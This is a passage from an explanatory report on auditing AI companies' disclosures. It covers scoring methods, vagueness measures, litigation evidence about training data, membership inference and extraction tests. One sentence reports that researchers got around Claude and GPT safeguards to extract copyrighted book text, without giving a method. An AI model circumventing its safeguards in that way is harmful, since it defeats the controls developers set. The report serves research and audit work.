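They agree on 40 of 50, so observed agreement is *p*ₒ = 0.8. Each says yes to 25 of the 50, or half. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of the time and both no another 25 per cent, so chance agreement is *p*ₑ = 0.5. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

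The raters' agreement had a kappa of 0.6, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Suppose the company is so secretive that both raters say yes to only 2 indicators and both say no to 38. As before, they disagree on the other 10, with each saying yes to 5. They still agree on 80 per cent. But each now says yes to 7 of 50, or 14 per cent, so chance agreement is 0.14² + 0.86² ≈ 0.76, and kappa falls to about 0.17. Two raters who say no to nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they don't read carefully, which matters for AI disclosures because most answers on some topics are no.

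Wan and colleagues report that their raters agreed on 89.4 per cent of scores, a raw rate that includes agreement by chance. The average score was about 31 before companies replied. If both raters said yes 31 per cent of the time, chance agreement was about 0.57 and kappa, which corrects for chance, was about 0.75. That is respectable, though the true figure would differ if one rater was stricter than the other.

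A weighted kappa is better when scores have several levels, as in STREAM and ES-Trace, because it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. In the ES-Trace study, two researchers separately scored 80 document-topic pairs and got a weighted kappa of 0.87.

An AI model produced the study's scores, and the researchers scored a sample of 230 pairs to check it. When the model rescored those pairs, it gave the same score every time, but it matched the human score exactly on only about 76 per cent of them. A rater can be consistent and still misread the question, and two people can agree because they share a misunderstanding. Auditors should therefore rewrite and rescore the indicators on which they disagreed, and ask somebody outside the project to score a few of the easy ones.

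### Where checklist scores mislead

A high score shows that a company answered the questions, but its answers may still be wrong. IBM told the index that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the main training run. That answer earned the point, but an outsider can't check it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet their whole standard even if the tests it describes were badly flawed. They aim to give readers enough detail to notice the flaws.

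Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 published test results and built a tool that reports completeness separately from whether others could repeat the test, who reported the result, and whether it can be compared with other results. The median test had only 10.7 per cent of the details they looked for. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases, and even a perfect completeness score can't show which organisation was right. Readers usually have no second figure to compare, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and test.

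Long documents have an advantage too. A 200-page system card has more chances to contain a qualifying sentence than a 10-page one, and a checklist doesn't deduct points for burying it. ES-Trace gives each topic the highest score that any document earned, so an extra document can raise the total but never lower it, even if it contradicts the others. Anthropic wrote "billions of tokens" in one statement and more than 10 trillion in another, and under such a rule the more precise statement would set the score. A fairer audit would give two scores, one for the document the reader is likely to open and one for everything the company has published. The gap between them would measure how much the company leaves readers to find for themselves.

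Companies also learn to write for the checklist. In 2025 the index team gave them sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the same format. This was partly a success, since the samples called for useful facts and IBM supplied them. The problem comes when a company discloses only enough to earn the point. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that it had trained a model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025, it reported "about 1,500 processors" for a newer model, split roughly 60:40 between the two makers. The second answer was less precise but earned the same score, because a yes-or-no indicator gives no extra credit for detail beyond its minimum.

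Stricter indicators would catch some of this, but changing them every year makes it impossible to tell whether companies have improved. It would be better to keep a few dozen indicators fixed, replace the rest, and reveal the new ones only after companies have published their documents.

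## Measuring vague language by computer

For the 2025 transparency index, two people scored each of 1,300 answers from only 13 companies. Researchers in finance, privacy and climate reporting often want to compare thousands of documents, so they use software to measure the wording. The simplest programs count words. Others rank terms by how vague people find them, or learn from sentences that people have labelled.

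The sentence "We carried out extensive safety testing before release" is a useful test case for each method. It contains almost no information, so a good measure of vagueness should flag it.

### Readability scores and word lists

In a draft of a paper published in 2008, Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, measured how hard companies' annual reports are to read. He used the Fog index:

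Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The Fog index is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text on first reading. It averaged 19.4 across 55,719 reports filed with the US regulator from 1994 to 2004, which the usual scale classes as unreadable. Editorials in the *Wall Street Journal* averaged 15.2.

Companies with lower earnings had foggier reports, but the difference was tiny. The stronger result was that profits tended not to last as well at companies with foggy reports. Managers may have been hiding that a good year was a fluke. The pattern was stronger where managers held more unexercised stock options, and so had more to gain from a high share price. But Li accepts that he can't prove the motive, because bad news may simply be harder to explain. Investors don't seem to have been fooled, as Fog didn't predict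 share returns over the next four years. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, a review, finds that such studies struggle to separate difficult wording from a complicated business.

The Fog index is also a poor guide to vagueness. The trial sentence has eight words, one of them long, so it scores 0.4 × (8 + 12.5) = 8.2, which is very easy reading. "We put 200 questions about failed virology experiments to the released model, with its safeguards switched off" scores about 11.5, and it is harder to read because it contains more information.

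Counting hedges is a more direct approach. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, built word lists for finance from 50,115 annual reports because a general-purpose dictionary had worked badly. Almost three-quarters of the words it counted as negative, such as "tax" and the "vice" in "vice-president", weren't negative in a financial report. A program that treats "general" and "can" as vague will make similar mistakes in AI documents, flagging "general-purpose model" and "the model can write code".

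One of Loughran and McDonald's word lists has 27 "weak modal" words, such as "could", "might" and "depending". Companies that used more of them had slightly worse share returns in the four days from filing, and more volatile share prices over the following year. They weren't significantly more likely to face lawsuits alleging accounting fraud. Reports with more strong words, such as "always" and "must", had the same pattern of returns and volatility, so the pattern isn't specific to hedging. The volatility may mean that some companies hedged because their prospects were uncertain. Loughran and McDonald caution that wording may just reflect other news in the report, such as the accounts.

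The trial sentence has no modal words, so this method misses it too.

### Ranking vague terms in privacy policies

In *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (2016), Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues collected the vague terms from 15 privacy policies and sorted them into four categories. The last two columns of the table apply these categories to invented safety-report sentences.

| Category | Some of the terms | Invented sentence | What it leaves open |
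|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | as needed, appropriate, from time to time | "We update the filter as needed." | When? |
| Generalisation | generally, typically, often | "The model generally refuses." | How often does it comply? |
| Modality | may, might, could, possibly | "Our testers may include virologists." | Did they? |
| Numeric quantifier | some, many, certain, various | "Various experts took part." | How many? |

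A plain count treats "likely" and "possibly" as equally vague. To find out whether readers agree, Bhatia and colleagues showed people pairs of statements and asked them to compare the two. They then used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each term a score β so that

P(readers find term *i* vaguer than term *j*) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

For example, if three in four readers found "possibly" vaguer than "may", the two scores would differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. The model turns many such comparisons into one ranking. The researchers also ranked combinations of vague terms, since a clause such as "we may generally share some data" contains three.

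In a separate set of surveys, vaguer wording made people less willing to share personal information. Vague wording could therefore hurt a company, at least with people who read the policy.

Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016) used the theory to score whole policies and compare those written under government rules with those that weren't. Kotal, Joshi and Joshi (2020), in *ViCLOUD*, reused the list of 40 terms to score 112 privacy policies and 108 terms of service from cloud companies. Their score averages the frequency of vague terms, reading difficulty and the frequency of words with several dictionary meanings. Multiple meanings can matter, because a contract that takes effect on "execution" might start when the customer signs it or when the customer carries it out. But most common words have several meanings, and at least 39 per cent of the words in every privacy policy counted as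 ambiguous. The score is also relative, because each measure runs from the lowest value in the collection to the highest, so adding one very bad policy can make all the others look better.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that about 75 per cent of sentences in AI companies' privacy policies had at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes", and that the policies were vaguer than those for software in general. Vagueness fell slightly after 2023, while the text became a little harder to read. The study suggests that companies may have added technical detail to be clearer, so a fair audit should score vagueness and readability separately.

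The 40 terms miss much of the vague language in statements about training data. Of the six vague phrases quoted earlier from OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic, only "data that may be protected by copyright" contains a listed term. The terms miss "data that we partner with third parties to access", "billions of tokens" and "we take steps to reduce the amount of personal information". They also miss the trial sentence, because "extensive" isn't on the list.

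### The cheap-talk index

Software can also learn to judge whether a sentence has any detail in it. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, did this for companies' climate promises. They used ClimateBERT, a language model for text about climate, to separate specific commitments from non-specific ones. In an article for PRI, a network of investors, they describe specific commitments as numerical and quantifiable. Their index is

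cheap-talk index = non-specific commitments / all commitments

A company that promises to "reduce our footprint" and to "cut emissions by 30 per cent by 2030" would score 1/2.

The 2022 working paper covers 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World share index. Companies made fewer empty promises when investors pressed them directly through climate initiatives, but voluntary disclosure frameworks still left room for them. Companies that made more empty promises also tended to have higher emissions and greater risk to their reputations.

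Calling vague language "cheap talk" is slightly misleading, because even a precise promise can be cheap talk in the economists' sense. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) makes a similar point about a related measure, which combines how much a company talks about climate with whether its emissions are rising. That measure can flag a company for investigation, but it doesn't compare a particular promise with what the company did.

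A classifier also has to recognise a commitment before it can judge whether it is specific. *ESGPT* (2026), which introduces a language model for sustainability reports, gives an example that all five models tested got wrong, including GPT-5.1 and ESGPT itself. A company had summarised a United Nations report on phasing out coal and expanding renewable energy. The models classed the paragraph as a climate commitment or action, although the company had promised nothing. One example chosen to show a weakness can't establish an error rate. But a classifier could easily make the same mistake with a safety report that describes what responsible developers ought to do.

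Counting only commitments can also leave out useful information. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) used language models to code climate reports and found that 42.9 per cent of companies with no explicit commitment still gave specific, verifiable disclosures. The index would similarly leave out test results and sample sizes in an AI safety report, because they describe what a company has done.

For safety reports, an auditor would need to write a new definition of "specific". A good start is the definition in *Climate-Eval* (2025), a set of tests for language models, which requires "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets". The trial sentence contains none of these, so a classifier that applied this definition correctly would flag it.

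### Language models as raters

Researchers can have a general-purpose language model rate a document by following written instructions, instead of training a classifier. This works best on privacy policies. In *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), a person labelled statements without seeing a language model's labels for them. When the two disagreed, a second person chose the more accurate label without knowing which was the model's. The second person never favored the human labels by a statistically significant margin, and favored the model's in four categories.

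*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) is a little less favourable. The best model reached an F1 score of 79.4 per cent against human labels. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. That score was higher than the agreement rates of at least four of the nine human annotators. But when labelling what a company itself collects from users, the model agreed with people slightly less than they agreed with one another.

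Models are more erratic when judging quality. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tested how well ten models could score technical documentation for compliance with the EU's AI Act. Agreement with legal experts was fairly good, and even the weakest model, o3 mini, had a kappa of 0.624. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of 120 excerpts. But o3 mini scored documents above the experts' median 54.2 per cent of the time and below it only 1.7 per cent, so an auditor who relied on it would be too lenient with companies.

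*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) used models to compare AI safety policy documents. The models' scores differed from human scores by one to two points on a five-point scale, although the human scorers largely agreed with each other. The study recommends having models draft summaries and point out differences for people to review.

Results for model cards are worse. *MetaGAI* (2026) had two doctoral students rate 100 model and data cards from one to five. Their scores correlated at only 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match, so people also find these cards hard to rate. The scores from GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models, correlated at 0.09 and 0.19 with those of the two students. Xu and colleagues got better results in their audit of ethical sourcing, probably because they built their scale from yes-or-no questions.

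*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) uses three models to classify each part of an AI model's documentation as detailed, mentioned or absent, and takes the majority classification. A majority vote reduces random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that all the models make, as all five did in the example about coal.

No published study appears to compare language models' ratings of AI companies' safety reports with human ratings of the same reports. Human scores for related documents could help to build such a study. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria, with a median score of 18 per cent. Until someone compares model and human ratings of safety reports, auditors will have to measure a model's error rate themselves.

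### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Suppose a safety report contains 50 commitments and a classifier marks 30 of them, or 60 per cent, as non-specific. An auditor has tested the classifier on commitments that people had labelled by hand. It flagged 90 per cent of the non-specific ones, a rate that statisticians call its sensitivity. It correctly left alone 80 per cent of the specific ones, which is its specificity. (That term has nothing to do with specific wording.)

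Let *t* be the true share of non-specific commitments. The classifier flags 90 per cent of those and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the rest:

0.60 = 0.9*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*) = 0.2 + 0.7*t*

*t* = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

The corrected share is 57 per cent, or about 29 commitments. In general,

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction is small here because the classifier misses about three non-specific commitments and wrongly flags about four specific ones, so the errors nearly cancel out. The correction matters more for clearer reports. If the classifier flagged 15 of the 50 commitments in a second report, or 30 per cent, the corrected share would be (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 14 per cent. The first report is therefore about four times as vague as the second, not twice as vague as the uncorrected figures suggest.

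The corrected share is accurate only if the error rates are. If the classifier's specificity on safety reports were 70 per cent instead of 80, the corrected share for the first report would fall from 57 to 50 per cent. An auditor who used error rates measured on climate reports could therefore get a very inaccurate estimate. If the formula gives a negative share, the error rates are probably wrong for that document, though chance can also cause this when few commitments are vague.

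Even with the right error rates, chance affects how many commitments the classifier gets wrong. The standard deviation of the number it flags is

√(28.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 21.4 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.4

With 50 commitments, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, or 7 after dividing by 0.7, so the 95 per cent margin is about 14 points either way. The true share could plausibly be between 43 and 71 per cent. A ranking of companies that differ by five points would mean very little.

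The correction also doesn't show which flags are wrong. About four of the 30 are, so somebody should read each flagged passage before accusing the company of vagueness.

### Where the measures fail

Precise statements about trivial matters score well. "Our safety team met every Tuesday from January to June" is specific and easy to verify, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the model is dangerous. If the company in the example added 25 promises of this kind, its uncorrected cheap-talk index would fall from 60 per cent (30/50) to 40 per cent (30/75).

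A company can also improve its score by leaving things out. If it deleted 20 of its vague promises instead, the index would fall to 10/30, or 33 per cent, although readers would know slightly less than before. Nor does the index penalise a report that never mentions a topic such as biology. An auditor can avoid this by having the software rate a company's answers to a fixed list of questions and count a missing answer as non-specific.

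Honest hedges score badly when a computer counts words from a list of vague terms. "We could not exclude our 20-point limit" contains one such word, "could", while "the experts did not find significant uplift" contains none, even though the first sentence is more informative. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) ran into the same difficulty with tools that advise companies on whether their AI systems comply with the law. On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in the tools' reports contained hedging language. The study counted this against the tools but accepted that some of it was appropriate, because the answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have.

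Writers can also change their wording to evade these measures. Loughran and McDonald chose long word lists partly because managers who knew that a few words hurt their share price would stop using them. Their negative list has 2,337 words, but their weak modal list has only 27, which a lawyer could easily avoid. "Data that may be protected by copyright" could become "data with a range of copyright statuses", which contains none of the 40 vague terms and is no clearer. A trained classifier is harder to evade by swapping words, but an AI company can run a published classifier on its own drafts and have a language model rewrite them until they pass.

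## Checking a disclosure against other evidence

A false statement can pass every checklist and classifier, so an auditor also needs evidence from outside the document. The easiest to get is what the company has told other people.

### Comparing a company with itself

An auditor can start with older versions of the document, which the company or the Internet Archive may have kept online. A passage that has become shorter deserves more attention than one that was always short, because the company once had the missing information and was willing to publish it.

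Readers can also check a disclosure against what the company tells regulators, investors, customers and courts. Companies tend to write these statements carefully, since a falsehood can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a case involving Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to describe what really happened in its reports to regulators. The public got the full account only after California suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge compared the two accounts and allowed key claims to proceed. The judge ruled only that the investors had alleged enough to continue, not that they had proved Cruise lied.

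The judge also distinguished between two phrases that Cruise had treated as interchangeable. Investors could sue over "Level 4" autonomy because an engineering standard defines it, but not over "fully driverless," which meant only that no safety driver sat in the car.

Pao and colleagues, lawyers writing for companies, recommend checking public statements for words such as "all" and "fully", and choosing plain language that is harder to measure against a technical definition. Cautious companies will follow this advice whether or not they have anything to hide, so some vagueness is good legal practice. Comparing two public statements may therefore reveal little unless at least one is specific.

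An auditor can also compare how precisely a company reports good and bad news. Suppose a system card has 20 results that flatter the model and 10 that don't, and the company gives figures for 18 of the flattering results but only 4 of the others. If the company's choice to give a figure were unrelated to whether the result was flattering, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that the results are independent, so it overstates the evidence if several come from one test. The auditor should also ask a colleague to black out the figures before anyone decides which results are flattering.

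### Signs that vagueness may be deliberate

| Sign | Example | Innocent reading | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail disappears as legal risk grows | Meta listed its sources for LLaMA but not for Llama 2. | Meta wanted to protect a better recipe. | Whether harmless details disappeared too |
| Good news comes with figures and bad news with adjectives | xAI gave exact benchmark scores for Grok 4.20 but wrote that a filter refuses "almost all" direct requests. | The company had no settled way to score the filter. | Whether it gives a figure when the same test goes well |
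| One document is precise and another is vague | OpenAI named Common Crawl in a European summary but not in its California statement. | The documents cover different models. | Whether the company updates the vaguer one |
| The company answers a different question | Anthropic described its models' outputs when the law asked about personal data in its datasets. | The writer thought this would be more useful. | Whether it answers the original question when someone asks again |
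| The company doesn't answer a direct question | Google didn't tell Fortune whether government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. | It had agreed to keep the tests confidential. | Whether the institutes will answer |

An innocent explanation often predicts something that an auditor can check. If Meta had cut its list of sources to save space, the Llama 2 paper would probably be short, but it has more than 70 pages and describes the later stages of training at length. It is less clear whether Meta cut the list because of legal risk. Authors filed *Kadrey v. Meta* on 7 July 2023, 11 days before Meta released Llama 2, so that suit is unlikely to have caused the omission. But other authors had sued OpenAI in June, and Meta's lawyers could have seen the risk before then. Protecting a training recipe is also a plausible motive, and nothing in the two papers rules it out.

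### What court records revealed

Lawsuits can expose documents that companies never meant to publish. In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of *Kadrey v. Meta*, most of them undisputed. The table compares these facts with what Meta had told the public.

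| Date | What Meta did | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Downloaded the shadow library LibGen to see whether its books would be useful for training | Nothing |
| February 2023 | Released Llama 1 | A list of sources that included Books3 |
| Spring 2023 | Decided to train on LibGen books, after an internal discussion that reached Mark Zuckerberg, and later abandoned talks about licences | Nothing |
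| July 2023 | Released Llama 2 | The data came from "publicly available sources" |
| Early 2024 | Downloaded Anna's Archive, a larger collection of shadow libraries | Nothing |
| April 2024 | Released Llama 3 | The model learned from over 15 trillion tokens from "publicly available sources" |

According to Judge Chhabria, the downloaded books were used in Llama's training data, but his summary of the facts does not match each download to a model. The sources he listed for Llama 1 and 2 include Books3 but not LibGen. The dates make it likely that LibGen books went into Llama 3, and if they did, "publicly available sources" included pirated books. An auditor should present this as an inference, because a download alone doesn't show which model was trained on the books.

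The gap between what a company downloaded and what it trained on is wider in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Anthropic downloaded 196,640 books from Books3 in early 2021, at least five million copies from LibGen that June, and at least two million from another pirate library in July 2022. It then trained various models on subsets of all three. In its July 2023 card for Claude 2, Anthropic described its data as public information from the internet, licensed datasets, and material from users and crowd workers. Readers could not tell from this that the company held more than seven million pirated books.

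The order also doesn't show which released version of Claude, if any, was trained on the pirated books. The *New York Times* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic said, as part of its settlement with the authors, that it had not used pirated works to build any AI it released publicly. That is compatible with the order, because a company trains many models that it never releases. In the order, Judge Alsup found that Anthropic became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books for legal reasons, although it kept its copies.

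Anthropic had the information to settle the matter. It gave the authors a spreadsheet of the data mixes behind various models and then took it back, and it resisted putting into the record which copies it had used. Because Anthropic had asked for a ruling in its favour and had to support the request with evidence, Judge Alsup wrote that "all deficiencies must be held against Anthropic". Readers of a disclosure can be sceptical of silence, but they have no such rule and can't penalise the company as a judge can.

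Companies also make admissions in court that they would be unlikely to put in a model card. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta told the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* in 2026 that file-sharing was the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk. Meta was defending itself against the remaining claim in the case, that it had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them.

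Even so, the court record has gaps after three years of litigation. *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026), from PayAuthors, a website that tracks these cases for authors, summarises testimony that Meta had no record of who approved LibGen. The site's *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that in October a judge ordered the company to name the people responsible and to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it later deleted. Missing records may be a sign of concealment, but engineers in a hurry also make decisions without writing them down.

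### Crawler logs and contractors

Website servers log visits, and most crawlers identify themselves by name, so a site owner can check a company's claim that its crawler stays away when asked. In July 2024, Anthropic said that it had blocked its crawler from Reddit. Reddit sued in June 2025, alleging that its logs showed more than 100,000 further visits by Anthropic's bots. Anthropic disputed the claims. Logs can be misleading, because anyone can run a crawler under another company's name, and a company can hide the name of its own. Logs also can't establish whether a company trained on a page, only that it collected it.

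Contractors can check claims about labour. In January 2023, *TIME* used payslips, contracts and interviews to show that Kenyan workers labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts with their employer, Sama, set a rate of $12.50 an hour. OpenAI could have truthfully published the higher figure, and only the workers or Sama could have shown how little of it the workers received.

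### Outside evaluators and FrontierMath

An outside evaluator can confirm or add to a company's account of a test. OpenAI's safety report on o3 mentioned testing by METR. In its own account, METR added that it had tested the model in a short time with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced better performance from the model. When a company names an outside evaluator, an auditor should look for the evaluator's own account.

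Evaluators can have undisclosed ties too. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back, and had agreed verbally not to train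 on them.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that agreement. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10 per cent. The lower score doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power, the set of problems had changed, and the released model was different from the December one. But readers of the December announcement could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI had never seen the problems. An auditor should ask who paid for the test and who had the answers whenever a score is impressive.

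### Membership inference

Outsiders can also test the model itself. Membership inference estimates whether a model was trained on a particular document by checking whether the model assigns the document a higher probability than it would have without that training. This baseline is hard to determine. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a writer who suspects a model was trained on her book can't work out how often such a test raises a false alarm, because she can't retrain the model without the book.

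In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. They could do this because the institute publishes its data and training recipe. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the institute's original, which had not been trained on either document in any pair.

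Even with this ideal comparison, a test calibrated to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unseen documents caught only 3.8 per cent of those the model had seen once. An adjusted score with separate thresholds for each type of document caught 31.4 per cent. Methods with no comparison model did little better than guessing.

Suppose an author thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company trained on her book, and the simpler test flags it. The test flags 38 of every 1,000 books in the training data and 10 of every 1,000 others, so the probability rises to 38/48, or 79 per cent. If only one candidate book in ten was in the data, a flag would be right 30 per cent of the time. If the test doesn't flag her book, the probability falls only from 50 per cent to 49.

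Collections are easier to detect than single documents. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test needed 13 matched pairs with the ideal comparison and 87 with the published model from before that stage of training. The auditor also needs similar documents that were certainly not in the model's training data, because training on some physics papers makes other physics papers more probable too. In the experiment, this effect raised the probability of unseen papers from the research archive arXiv by almost twice as much as inclusion raised the probability of the inserted papers.

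Repetition also makes a paper easier to detect, and the test caught most papers that the researchers had inserted between four and eight times. But Banaei and colleagues studied one small, open model, and it isn't clear how well their error rates apply to larger ones. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't release the word-by-word probabilities that the method needs.

### Extraction

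If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, and the prompt didn't contain that passage, the model almost certainly trained on it. Short matches can be coincidences. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured the risk with Wikipedia text. Given the start of a passage, OLMo 2 32B completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5 per cent of passages from its training data and for 1.8 per cent of similar passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent successes were therefore false alarms. They recommend scoring the suspect passage and *N* similar passages that the model can't have seen, then calculating

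*p* = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If one of 199 unseen passages scores at least as high as the suspect passage, *p* is 2/200, or 1 per cent. With 19 unseen passages, *p* can't fall below 5 per cent, however striking the match. The comparison also addresses the objection that models sometimes produce text they never trained on, because the unseen passages show how often that happens.

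In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models. Their experiments covered 11 books in copyright, and most recovered 10 per cent or less.

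A company may have trained a model on a book even if testers can't extract the book from the model. Meta trained Llama 1 and 2 on Books3, which contained books by all the plaintiffs in Kadrey v. Meta, yet its expert could not get more than 50 tokens of their work from any Llama model. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60 per cent of tests on the Llama model most prone to repeating its training data. The judge considered this too little text to matter for copyright, but the same result could be good evidence that the model was trained on the books.

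Extraction also reveals little about where the company got its copy. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) addresses this by searching for extracted passages in two large collections of web pages. About 90 per cent of the passages longer than 150 words weren't in either, while 80 of the 81 books tested were in Books3 or LibGen. Cooper argues that the study's headline estimates of how much of each book the models had memorised are invalid because they count matches as short as five words, but accepts that the long passages are real. The long passages suggest that the developers had complete books, but don't show that the books were pirated, because a company could have bought and scanned them, as Anthropic did with millions of others.

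### Planted markers

An author can avoid the false-alarm problem by planting a marker. She writes 1,000 nonsense sentences and publishes one of them, chosen at random. A model that wasn't trained on that sentence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than the other 999. Zhang and colleagues consider this approach sound, along with extracting the text from the model and hiding statistical patterns in the text.

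Detecting whether a model was trained on a particular book is hard in practice. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, hid invented passages in books and trained a small model on those books. They could reliably detect only long passages that they had repeated many times, and their best detection score was 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer that removes repeated text would probably remove many of these traps, and an author can't add one to a copy that a company already has.

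Benchmark designers can use markers too. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a method in which they reword a test, publish one version and keep others private, then check whether a model assigns the published version a higher probability. The check is useful because even brief exposure to a test can raise a model's score. In *Hubble* (2025), models began to memorise test questions after seeing them once, but improved little or not at all on unseen questions. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers insert some test questions into the training data at known rates, to estimate how much exposure inflates a score and correct for it.

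### Why broad statements escape these tests

All of these tests start with a particular text, but most training-data statements describe categories and totals. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen and colleagues argue that the broad facts California requires are "too general to verify with only model access". A model may have learned from a book without repeating it, and the same text can appear in several sources. Questioning a chatbot can't establish whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid its labellers. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking whether the company used the data it listed and checking whether it listed everything it used. The second is much harder, because an outsider has to guess what is missing before testing for it.

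The argument is strongest for amounts and for claims of completeness. A flat denial such as "we used no copyrighted books" is easier to test, because one long extracted passage from a novel would refute it. If the company replaces that denial with "our data may include copyrighted material", nothing could refute it, including the tests described here.

Shen and colleagues suggest that rights holders could get a yes-or-no answer on whether a particular work is in the training data. Someone with access to the data would still have to check the answers. A company could also register a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and later prove that it had used nothing else. Proving this is currently difficult for large models, though, and even a small change to a text produces a different fingerprint.

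### Which evidence could refute which claim

| Claim | Evidence that could refute it | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not train on this book." | A long extracted passage, a planted marker or the company's data records | Anyone who can query the model, for extraction; the author, for a marker; the company and sometimes its opponents in court, for records |
| "We used only licensed or lawfully acquired data." | Download logs, purchase records and contracts | The company, its suppliers and litigants |
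| "Our data may include copyrighted works." | None | Nobody |
| "We used 12 trillion tokens, four-fifths of them from web pages." | Training records | The company, and regulators where the law lets them demand records |
| "Our crawler respects robots.txt." | Server logs | Website owners and the companies that host their sites |
| "Our contractors pay fair wages." | Payslips and contracts | Workers and contractors |
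| "The test questions were not in our training data." | Much better scores on published questions than on similar private ones | The test's designers, if they kept some questions private |
| "The model scored 25 per cent." | A repeat of the test on the same version with the same settings | Outside evaluators, if the company still offers that version |
| "Independent experts found no serious risk." | The experts' own report | The experts, if their contract lets them publish |
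| "Our filter stops 97 per cent of harmful requests." | Independent attempts to get past it | Evaluators with the company's permission; other users risk losing their accounts |

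## California's training-data law: twelve topics and no form

Outsiders can refute a precise claim about training data but not a vague one, so it matters whether a law can make companies more precise. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, lists the topics a developer has to cover but, unlike the European Union's rules, provides no form for the answers.

### Who must publish, and what

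The law's main provision, section 3111 of the California Civil Code, requires developers to post documentation about a generative AI system's training data on their websites before making the system available to Californians, free or for payment. They must do so again before each substantial modification. The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022.

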